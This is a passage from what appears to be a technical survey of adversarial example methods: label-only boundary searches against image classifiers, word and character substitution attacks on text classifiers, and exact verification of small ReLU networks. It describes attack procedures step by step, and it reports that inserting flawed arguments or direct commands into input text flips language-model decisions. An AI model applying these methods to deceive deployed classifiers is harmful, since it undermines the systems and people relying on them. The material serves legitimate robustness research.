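The Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those from gradient searches. Brendel and colleagues reported squared distances averaged over all input values. Converted to ℓ2, the median on a CIFAR-10 network was 0.13 for both the Boundary Attack and DeepFool, and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's method. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the medians were 0.12, 0.11 and 0.18, in the same order. The attack can therefore find the nearby boundary without gradients, and it also works on networks with misleading gradients.

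Searching with only the predicted label takes many more queries than searching with gradients. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image. Carlini and Wagner's method used 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, and DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack ten times on one image. The runs ended at two different perturbations of similar size. No small step from either one brought the search closer to the original image, and the labels of nearby inputs are not enough to determine whether another part of the boundary is closer. Like the gradient searches, label-only searches give only upper bounds on the minimum distance.

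### Estimating the normal from labels

The Boundary Attack learns nothing from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes to estimate the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. At a boundary point x, their method tries B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and computes

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + r·u_b) u_b

Here r is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the classifier mislabels the point and −1 if it labels it correctly. Directions that lead into the wrong-label region keep their sign, and the others are reversed. Their components along the boundary then tend to cancel out, while their components across it add up.

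Take a toy classifier with two inputs, a and b, that gives the wrong label whenever a + 2b > 0. The original is at (−3, −1) and the search starts from the mislabelled point (3, 1). Binary search finds the boundary at (0, 0), a distance of 3.16 from the original. Four queries around that point give:

| Direction tried | a + 2b has the sign | φ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | +1 | (1, 0) |
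| (0.6, 0.8) | + | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | + | +1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, −1) | − | −1 | (0, 1) |

The average is (0.2, 0.6), which points about 8° away from the true normal, (1, 2). The search follows this estimate into the wrong-label region, with a first step equal to the current distance to the original, 3.16, and reaches (1, 3). Another binary search, from (1, 3) back towards the original, finds the boundary at (−1.33, 0.67). This round reduces the distance from 3.16 to 2.36, compared with a minimum of 2.24.

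HopSkipJump repeats this cycle, starting with 100 directions and using more directions and shorter steps each round. If a step lands on a correctly labelled point, the method halves the step until the label is wrong. Binary search always stops slightly on the wrong-label side, so φ tends to be +1 for more than half of the directions. The method corrects for this by subtracting the average of φ from each value.

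Chen and colleagues proved that, with two classes and a smooth boundary, a version of the search that uses the true normal converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point must have this property, but other points can have it too, so the search may not find the nearest one, as with SuperDeepFool. Chen and colleagues also warn that a search for a particular wrong label may get trapped in a bad local minimum if it starts from an arbitrary image of that class.

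### Distance as a function of direction

Ray-search methods describe the problem differently. For each direction θ from the original image x, let g(θ) be the distance to the first mislabelled point:

g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : the classifier mislabels x + λθ/‖θ‖ }

The smallest value of g over all directions is the minimal distance. Unlike the label, g usually changes gradually as the direction θ changes, so a search can adjust θ to reduce g. OPT, published in 2019, estimates the slope by measuring g in slightly tilted directions, but each measurement takes a full binary search.

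Its successor, Sign-OPT, checks only whether a tilt makes the distance longer or shorter, which takes one query. The searcher moves the current distance, g(θ), from the original in the tilted direction. If the classifier mislabels the point there, the tilted direction reaches the boundary sooner. In the toy example, the direction from the original to (0, 0) has g = 3.16. Going 3.16 in the direction (1, 1) leads to (−0.76, 1.24), where the label is wrong, so that direction is better. Going equally far in the direction (1, 0) leads to (0.16, −1), where the label is correct, so that direction is worse. To estimate the slope, Sign-OPT typically adds up about 200 random tilts, each weighted by +1 or −1.

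In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the accuracy of this estimate for random tilts at right angles to each other. With q tilts and d input values, the average cosine between the estimated and true slopes is close to √(2q/(πd)). For 200 tilts, this is 0.20 (about 78°) on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.03 (about 88°) on an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. HopSkipJump's sum has the same form and is inaccurate in the same way. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) reports such large errors in the estimated normal that its method does not rely on the normal when locating the boundary within a plane.

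RayS, from 2020, searches for the direction with the shortest distance to the decision boundary without estimating a slope. It works in ℓ∞ and considers only directions in which every value moves by the same amount, up or down, so a direction is a list of +1s and −1s. RayS starts with all +1s and tries flipping the first half of the list, then the second half, then quarters, eighths and smaller blocks, keeping each flip that shortens the distance. Flipping whole blocks works because the gradients of neighbouring pixels often have the same sign.

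Chen and colleagues compared three of these searches on the same images. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance after a given number of queries.

| Search | CIFAR-10: 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | ImageNet: 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

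On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 well before 5,000 queries. After 20,000, it was close to the size that gradient searches find on similar networks. ImageNet is much harder because its images have about 50 times as many values, and HopSkipJump had not converged after 25,000 queries. The Boundary Attack eventually finds much smaller perturbations. In Brendel and colleagues' test, also on a ResNet-50, its median was 0.12, but it took about 60 times as many queries as in the last column.

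### Momentum, smaller spaces and borrowed gradients

Later methods try to get more from each query. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum to Sign-OPT. Their method, ARS-OPT, keeps a second direction m that accumulates the slopes from earlier rounds. It estimates the next slope at a point between the two,

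θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm

and then uses that estimate to update both θ and m. This gives the search a preview of where it is heading. If g were smooth and convex, an idealised version of the method would bring the error down in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. Convexity is a strong assumption here, because it rules out the false minima in which a search can get stuck.

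A second way to reduce the number of queries is to draw the random directions from a smaller space. Xu and colleagues used patterns with 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 values instead of the 268,203 in a 299 × 299 image. By Ma and colleagues' formula, this makes the estimate more than five times as accurate for the part of the slope that such patterns can represent, which is worthwhile as long as that part is not too small. QEBA, a 2020 variant of HopSkipJump, uses the same idea. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead estimates the normal in the compressed space of an image generator.

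Gradients can also come from a substitute, a different network whose weights the searcher can read. Ma and colleagues' method, Prior-OPT, finds the substitute's boundary along the current direction and computes the slope of the substitute's distance there. It then tests this borrowed slope on the target model, so a misleading substitute gets little weight. The method combines the random tilts into one direction using one query each, and runs full binary searches only on that direction and the borrowed one. For CIFAR-10 images, the theory predicts a better estimate once the cosine between the borrowed and true slopes exceeds about 0.014, although this doesn't count the queries used by the extra binary searches.

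A substitute helps more when it resembles the target. After 10,000 queries against Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT's mean distance was 9.90. Using ResNet-50, a different type of network, as a substitute reduced it only to 9.63. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, reduced it to 4.90, and using five substitutes reduced it to 2.58.

Xu and colleagues' method, PARS-OPT, combines momentum with gradients from other models. They compared it with earlier searches on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their figures are means, which a few difficult images can raise considerably, so they are not comparable with the medians above.

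| Search | Inception-v4: 2,000 queries | 10,000 | Swin Transformer: 2,000 queries | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT, two substitutes | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
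| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone does not reliably help. Against Swin Transformer it did better than Sign-OPT, but on Inception-v4 it did slightly worse from 4,000 queries onwards. Searching a smaller space or using a substitute network made much more difference, and both use outside knowledge. Searching a smaller space assumes that useful perturbations are smooth, while using a substitute requires white-box access to a related network. On Inception-v4, QEBA's 2020 result is better than ARS-OPT's when ARS-OPT searches its smaller space.

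### Comparing directions cheaply

RayS uses binary search to measure the distance to the boundary along a candidate direction. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) observed in *ADBA* that choosing the better of two directions does not require knowing either distance exactly. Their method tests both directions at the same distance. If only one direction gives a wrong label, that direction is better, and the comparison takes just two queries. If both labels are wrong, the method tries a shorter distance, and if both are correct, a longer one. A version that picks each trial distance from the typical distribution of boundary distances needs about four queries per pair, while locating a single boundary crossing to within 0.001 takes about ten.

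In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept these comparisons and improved the starting direction. DPAttack, their method, generates random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the image and takes the sign of the noise at each value as the starting direction. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS's list of +1s. DPAttack then flips runs of neighbouring values that share a sign, which reduces the number of choices from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000.

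Liu and colleagues tested the three sign-based methods on 200 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The table shows the share of images that ResNet-50 mislabelled and, in the last column, the median number of queries for successful searches.

| Search | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 263 |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 102 |
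| DPAttack | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 39 |

These numbers look far better than the thousands of queries in the earlier tables, partly because the task is easier. The budget of 0.05 is more than three times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and a search can stop as soon as it is within that budget. HopSkipJump had a success rate of only 21% after 5,000 queries in the same test. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results, where its median ℓ∞ distance on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after the same number of queries. The two teams probably used different settings, so the lead of the sign-based methods over HopSkipJump may be smaller than this test suggests.

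Adversarial training removes most of DPAttack's advantage over RayS. With 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the better version of DPAttack succeeded on 22.5% of images and RayS on 20.5%.

Reaching one particular wrong label is harder still, because most directions never enter that class's region. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a photograph of the desired class. It rotates, crops or recolours the photograph, or adds noise to it, then takes the sign of its difference from the original image at each pixel value and tests the resulting direction with a single query. Once a direction works, RayS refines it. With 5,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.03, GuidedRay produced the chosen label for 81.0% of images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 69.5% for the next-best method and 38.9% for RayS. On an adversarially trained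 network, it succeeded on 5.7% of images, and no other method exceeded 1.3%.

### What theory guarantees for sign-based search

Liu and colleagues also asked how many directions guarantee a good one. Their first theorem concerns random lists of +1s and −1s. To find one whose cosine with the gradient is at least ζ, with probability 1 − p, it is enough to try

m ≥ ln(1/p) · e^(C·d·ζ²)

lists, where d is the number of input values and C is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, a cosine of 0.1 and an even chance of success, taking C = 1 gives about 15 trillion tries. For an ImageNet image, the number has more than 650 digits.

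The bound is very loose. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, the cosine of a random list is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A cosine of 0.1 is then about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, and it takes around 46 million tries to have an even chance of reaching it. That is still far more than the few hundred queries RayS typically needs.

Much of the gap comes from the way RayS searches. It does not draw each list afresh but keeps every flip that helps. A second theorem covers this block-by-block search and gives a lower bound on how well the final list d* matches the signs of the gradient ∇L:

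sign(∇L) · d* ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G) · (1 − ϖ)

Here G is an upper limit on the size of any gradient entry, and ϖ is the sum of the losses from choosing a less useful block at each stage. The theorem gives no value for ϖ or for the number of queries, and its guarantee is empty if ϖ reaches 1. In practice, a search can succeed with a rough match to the gradient. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for the top 20–30% of gradient entries was enough to change the label of more than 70% of images.

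Even a perfect match would only reproduce the direction of the fast gradient sign method, whose perturbations were much larger than DeepFool's, so it would not guarantee finding the nearest boundary point.

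## Search over words and characters in text classifiers

The image searches described so far move in small steps, which text does not allow. A text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A gradient search could adjust those numbers slightly, but almost none of the resulting embeddings would match an actual word.

Moving each point to the nearest real word does not solve the problem. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that viewers overlook a small change to every pixel, but readers notice when every word changes, even if each new word is close to the old one. A single swap, such as "bad" for "good", can also change the correct label. A text search therefore needs rules about which edits are allowed, and the smallest successful perturbation depends on those rules as well as on the classifier.

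The number of possible edits grows very quickly. Suppose a review has 20 words and the rules permit ten substitutes for each.

| Words swapped | Possible texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 1,140,000 |
| Any number | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

A search can try every swap individually, and perhaps every pair of swaps. With more swaps than that, it has to skip some combinations, so the number of edits it finds is an upper bound on the minimum.

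### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used example. The method needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients.

A classifier might give the invented review "A charming film with a clever plot and lovely music" a score of 0.94 for "favourable". TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score falls.

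| Word deleted | Favourable score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| clever | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| lovely | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| plot | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| music | 0.93 | 0.01 |

It ignores common words such as "a" and "with", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It starts with the word at the top of the list, "charming", and collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings (a cosine of at least 0.7), using a set of embeddings built for finding synonyms. The candidates might be "charm", "glamorous", "delightful" and "cute".

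TextFooler applies two filters to the candidates. A grammar tagger rejects "charm" because it is a noun. A sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, compares the sentence with and without each swap and rejects "glamorous" because it changes the sentence too much. TextFooler then runs the classifier on the sentence with each remaining option. "Delightful" gives a score of 0.95 and "cute" gives 0.66. Neither changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "cute", which lowers the score more, and moves on to "clever".

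| Text so far | Favourable score |
|---|---|
| cute film, smart plot | 0.61 |
| cute film, cunning plot | 0.42 |
| cute film, crafty plot | 0.38 |

Both "cunning" and "crafty" make the classifier label the review unfavourable. TextFooler picks the successful candidate whose sentence is closest to the original, say "cunning", and stops. The result, "A cute film with a cunning plot and lovely music", differs from the original in two of its ten words.

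One change might have been enough. Suppose "A charming film with a crafty plot and lovely music" scores 0.48. TextFooler would not find this text, because it had already swapped in "cute" and does not undo earlier swaps.

The word ranking accounts for much of TextFooler's effect. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT, a Google language model they had trained further to classify text. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When it picked words at random and changed the same share of them, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the sentence-similarity filter reduced accuracy further, to 6.2%, but also lowered the average similarity to the original text.

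Older networks did even worse than BERT. On longer film reviews from IMDB, Jin and colleagues reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words (seven or eight words in a review of average length). But edits found against one network often failed on others, which still labelled 75–90% of the edited reviews correctly.

### Substitutes from a language model

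TextFooler looks up substitutes for each word without regard to the sentence around it. Two methods from 2020 instead find substitutes that fit the context by using BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words in a very large body of text.

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) rank words by hiding each one instead of deleting it. They then run the complete sentence through BERT once and take its most likely words at each position as candidate replacements. They leave the original word visible at this step because hiding it loses too much information. In "I like the" followed by a gap, for example, "dog" fits as well as "cat". BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks they use a dictionary to remove the antonyms.

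The table compares this method with TextFooler and with the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, described below. All three methods attacked versions of BERT that had been trained for each task. The genetic search covered only 50 of the film reviews and 50 of the articles from the fake-news detection task.

| Texts (average length) | Search | Accuracy before → after | Words changed | Queries per text |
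|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (215 words) | BERT-Attack | 90.9% → 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| | TextFooler | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | Genetic | 90.9% → 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| News topics (43 words) | BERT-Attack | 94.2% → 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| | TextFooler | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | Genetic | 94.2% → 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| Fake-news detection (885 words) | BERT-Attack | 97.8% → 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
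| | TextFooler | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | Genetic | 97.8% → 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |

In the fake-news test, TextFooler changed about 100 words per article and BERT-Attack about ten. TextFooler therefore changed far more words than needed, at least under BERT-Attack's looser rules about what counts as a substitute. Jin and colleagues also found that it was easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to do the reverse.

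*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses BERT to insert words as well as replace them. It either hides a word or adds a gap next to it, and BERT fills the gap. In "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad" in place of "good", so a sentence encoder rejects texts that are too different from the original. A replacement must also be the same part of speech as the word it replaces.

On Yelp reviews, replacing words reduced BERT's accuracy from 95% to 31%, inserting words reduced it to 25%, and doing both at each position reduced it to 12%. TextFooler reduced it to 27%. Insertion leaves every original word in place, and the new words need not be negative. BERT classified "This film offers many delights and surprises" as favourable, but classified "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" as unfavourable.

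### Gradients and single characters

Gradients can still help with text if a search uses them to rank whole swaps. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced a method of the same name that represents each character as a list with a 1 in the slot for that character and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one slot to another. To first order, the swap changes the loss by

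∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the values in the two slots. If the gradient is 0.3 for the existing letter and 1.8 for the new one, the estimated rise in the loss is 1.5. One forward and one backward pass through the network therefore rank every possible swap. With 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, trying them all directly would take 13,800 forward passes.

The estimate can be wrong because a swap is a full jump from 0 to 1. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each edit and tracks several promising sets of edits at once, ten in the main test. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, since every later character in the word shifts by one place.

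Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a news classifier that reads text character by character. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, but only if the resulting word was not a known one. On average, changing 4.18% of the characters was enough to change the classifier's prediction. In a story about the South African township of Soweto, changing only "mood" to "mooP" switched the prediction from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. A character-level network builds an embedding for any string of letters, and the embedding of a misspelling can be close to those of unrelated words. The nearest neighbours of "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral".

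Changing whole words was much harder under strict rules. Ebrahimi and colleagues required an embedding similarity of at least 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they allowed at most two swaps. Under these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that a film-review classifier had labelled correctly. In one example, a scathing review said "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" changed the label. TextFooler almost always succeeded against the same type of network, also on short film reviews, but it used a lower similarity threshold and did not limit the number of swaps. The two studies used different data and embeddings, but the large difference in success rates suggests that the rules matter as much as the search method.

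Single-character changes also affect more recent models. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP can also classify news by comparing a text with the name of each topic. When a search could change one character per text, a large version of CLIP had a robust accuracy of 44.5%. Some of these changes may have altered the text's meaning, because the search could turn one English word into another.

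### Genetic search

Greedy searches commit to one swap at a time. Alzantot and colleagues instead keep a population of 60 edited versions of a text and improve them over up to 20 generations:

1. Score each version by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label.
2. Pick pairs of versions at random, favouring those with higher scores.
3. Create a new version from each pair, taking each word from one of the two at random.
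4. Change one more word in the new version, choosing the substitute that most raises the wrong label's score.

For each word, the search finds the eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted for synonyms and keeps the four that fit best according to a language model. It may change up to 20% of the words, and it stops as soon as the classifier mislabels one version of the text.

Against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, the search succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. Both followed the same rules for edits, so the difference in results comes from the search method.

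*TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for running these methods, defines each attack by its goal, the edits it can make, the constraints on them and the search method. New methods often change several of these parts at once, so few other comparisons are as clean. Jin and colleagues, for example, compared TextFooler's 5.1% of words changed with the 14.7% changed by Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search, both for LSTMs on film reviews. But TextFooler considered up to 50 substitutes per word, and Alzantot and colleagues had cut the reviews to 100 words. TextFooler changed about 11 words and the genetic search at most about 15, a much smaller gap.

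The same issue affects GAversary, a genetic search that Singh, Brownlee and Elawady presented in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026). GAversary picks words at random and chooses substitutes that fit the four words on either side. The researchers compared it with BAE and with A2T, a gradient-guided method from 2021, on a BERT news classifier.

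| Search | Accuracy before → after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAversary | 95.1% → 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |
| BAE | 95.1% → 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| A2T | 95.1% → 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |

GAversary was the strongest of the three, but its advantage may come partly from looser rules. It sets no limits on part of speech or sentence similarity, and it sometimes replaced "the" with "per". GAversary is also not clearly stronger than the earlier methods, since TextFooler had reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 12.5% on the same collection of news stories, although it changed 22% of the words.

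### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who can see only the classifier's labels cannot rank words by how much they affect the score. *TextDecepter* (2020) identifies this as the main obstacle. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so the result is usually the same whichever word is deleted.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that starts well past the decision boundary and works back, as label-only searches do for images. It replaces randomly chosen words, up to 30% of the text, with random synonyms until the label is wrong. It then restores the original words one by one, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, and stops when the next restoration would bring back the correct label.

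In the invented review, the random start might be "A cute film with a crafty plot and lovely tune", with three words changed. The label stays wrong when "charming" and then "music" are restored, but restoring "clever" would correct it, so "crafty" stays. The search ends with a single swap, which TextFooler missed. The result depends on luck, because a random start with "smart" instead of "crafty" might never have crossed the boundary.

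A genetic search then improves the result. It scores each version by its similarity to the original text, since no classifier scores are available, and discards any version the classifier labels correctly. For each changed word, it first tries restoring the original word and then looks for a closer synonym.

### Training on edited texts

In early experiments, adversarial training helped text classifiers less than image classifiers. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 edited film reviews to the training data and retrained the network. It labelled nearly all of those reviews correctly, but a new search run on the retrained network succeeded as often as before. When Jin and colleagues tried the same approach with BERT, its accuracy on short film reviews under attack by TextFooler rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the share of words TextFooler had to change rose from 16.7% to 21.0%.

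Ebrahimi and colleagues instead generated new edits throughout training, as image researchers do, and the success rate of HotFlip's character swaps fell from 98.2% to 69.3%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also generated new edits at each step, training CLIP's text encoder so that changing one character barely moved its output. Robust accuracy rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. The new edits may explain the better results, but both studies also used character edits, and there are fewer of those to learn than word edits.

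### Whether the edits keep the meaning

Several teams tested whether edited texts keep their correct label by asking people to label the original and edited versions. The table shows how often people's answers matched the correct label.

| Edits | Texts | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, characters | News topics | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| BERT-Attack | Film reviews | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | Sentence pairs | 90% | 70% |
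| TextFooler | Three sets of reviews | 90–96% | 79–83% |
| BAE, replacement | Three sets of reviews | 90–96% | 84–85% |
| BAE, replacement and insertion | Three sets of reviews | 90–96% | 79–84% |

The last three rows come from Garg and Ramakrishnan, who used only edits that had fooled BERT. People still labeled at least 79% of these texts correctly, so most of BERT's errors on them are real, though its new answer may be reasonable for some. The papers that introduced the other word-based methods reported similar or slightly better results. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the original and edited versions of brief film reviews the same label 92% of the time. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 92.3% of answers from 20 volunteers matched the original label.

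Word substitutions are more likely to change the correct answer in tasks that depend on exact meaning. In the sentence-pair task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. Swapping "kid" for "girl" therefore changes the correct answer, though it would hardly affect the tone of a film review.

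An edit can also keep the label but change the meaning. Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how different the two versions were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very different. The average was 2.23, which they described as a small difference, though the midpoint of the scale is 2.5. Singh and colleagues did not test their edits on people, but they list some factual changes. A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a story about the US Senate, and all three methods tended to replace names, for example swapping Melbourne for another Australian city. Replacing the city in a news story changes what it reports, even though the topic may stay the same.

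In the CLIP study, Abad Rocamora and colleagues give a much higher estimate, that 56.5% of one method's attacks change the meaning of the sentence, and use it as a reason to study character edits instead. The figure comes from a 2023 paper by Hou and colleagues about their own attacks, so it describes that method and not word substitution in general. It is consistent with the label tests above, because an edit can change what a review says while leaving it clearly favourable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite Morris and colleagues (2020) and Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) for the broader claim that word edits often fail to preserve meaning.

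Automatic similarity scores cannot establish whether an edited text keeps its original meaning. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's test, the sentence encoder scored texts with both replacements and insertions as closer to the originals than texts with replacements alone, but people labelled the texts with replacements alone more accurately and rated them as more natural. Researchers often use the same encoder to filter edits during a search and to report how similar the results are to the originals, so a high score partly reflects the filter.

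### Language models as classifiers

Most of these experiments targeted networks trained for a single task, but a large language model can classify text without such training if a prompt describes the task. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase changed the labels that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B assigned only about 0–1% of the time. Adaptive rewriting changed labels far more often, but they acknowledge that it sometimes changed the content too.

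Fixed edits, however, are a weak test of how close the decision boundary is. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) applied a preset series of misspellings, spaces and polite phrases to a few spam messages, and none got past a filter based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Yet BERT classifiers are highly vulnerable to attacks that search for effective edits.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, ran searches against Jev, a newer kind of language model that returns a decision instead of text. The decision can be a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. They wrote or collected 862 questions, such as which category a customer's message belongs to, and edited the accompanying text. They counted only decisions that were correct before the edit, and used language models to discard edits that changed the right answer. Sending the same request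 again gave a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time.

The table shows the share of correct decisions that each kind of edit changed. For the eight open models, Hu and colleagues reused the edits found against Jev without searching again, so the figures in the last column are lower bounds.

| Edit | Jev | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered answer options | 2.4% | 0–4.9% |
| One passage paraphrased | 8.0% | 5.3–13.6% |
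| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2–10.4% |
| Characters changed | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% |
| Someone else's opinion added | 57.5% | 53.8–90.8% |
| Flawed argument added | 77.2% | 55.0–96.0% |
| Direct command added | 92.0% | 52.8–89.7% |

The synonym search works much like TextFooler. It finds the words that matter most and replaces them greedily, using up to 256 queries. It changed only 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions, whereas TextFooler changed about 85% of BERT's on film reviews. Part of the difference comes from stricter checking, since the review kept only 69% of the synonym edits and may have discarded many that worked. But even if every discarded edit had changed Jev's decision, the success rate would have been only about 37%. The tasks also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

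Searching still made a large difference. For a sample of questions, Hu and colleagues compared the full search with the first edit that a language model proposed. The first character, word and sentence edits changed only 0.8% of decisions. Successful searches took a median of 109 queries for synonym edits and 578 for character edits.

Adding a flawed argument takes far less searching. Successful additions of background, opinions, arguments or commands took a median of 24 queries. One question asked which category fits a customer's message about how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day. The correct answer was "limit", and Jev kept it with full confidence after character, word and sentence edits. When the text also argued that the answer must be the account balance, Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. Measured by the usual count of changed words, an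 added argument is a much larger perturbation than a few synonyms, and any reader can see it, but it doesn't change the correct answer.

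## Exact distances and guaranteed lower bounds

The searches described so far give only upper bounds on the minimum distance. For a small network, a solver can cover every possibility and find the exact minimum. For larger networks, researchers can usually prove only a certified radius.

### From a network to linear problems

In many image networks, the nonlinearity comes from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. If we fix which case applies to each ReLU, the network becomes linear, and finding the nearest boundary point in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ becomes a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

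A toy classifier has two inputs, p and q, and one ReLU. Its score is 3 − p − 2·max(q − 1, 0), and the label is correct when the score is positive. The search starts at (0, 0), where the score is 3.

- If the ReLU is off (q ≤ 1), the score is 3 − p, which reaches zero at p = 3. The ℓ∞ distance is 3.
- If the ReLU is on (q ≥ 1), the score is 5 − p − 2q, which reaches zero when p and q are both 5/3. The ℓ∞ distance is 1.67.

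The minimum is therefore 1.67. A gradient search would miss it, because q has no effect on the score near (0, 0). The search would change only p and stop at a distance of 3.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, put all of them into a single problem. If a ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, these constraints describe its output y exactly:

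y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

With l = −2 and u = 3, setting a = 0 forces y to be 0 and x to be at most 0. Setting a = 1 forces y to equal x and x to be at least 0. The full problem combines these constraints with the linear layers, the pixel limits and the requirement that a wrong logit is at least as high as the correct one. Minimising the perturbation's size under all of them gives the exact distance.

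This is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver first lets each variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance. If this bound does not settle the question, the solver picks one ReLU and repeats the process for each of its two cases.

### Exact results on small networks

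*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Its solver extends the simplex method for linear programs. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the mismatch, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after five repairs.

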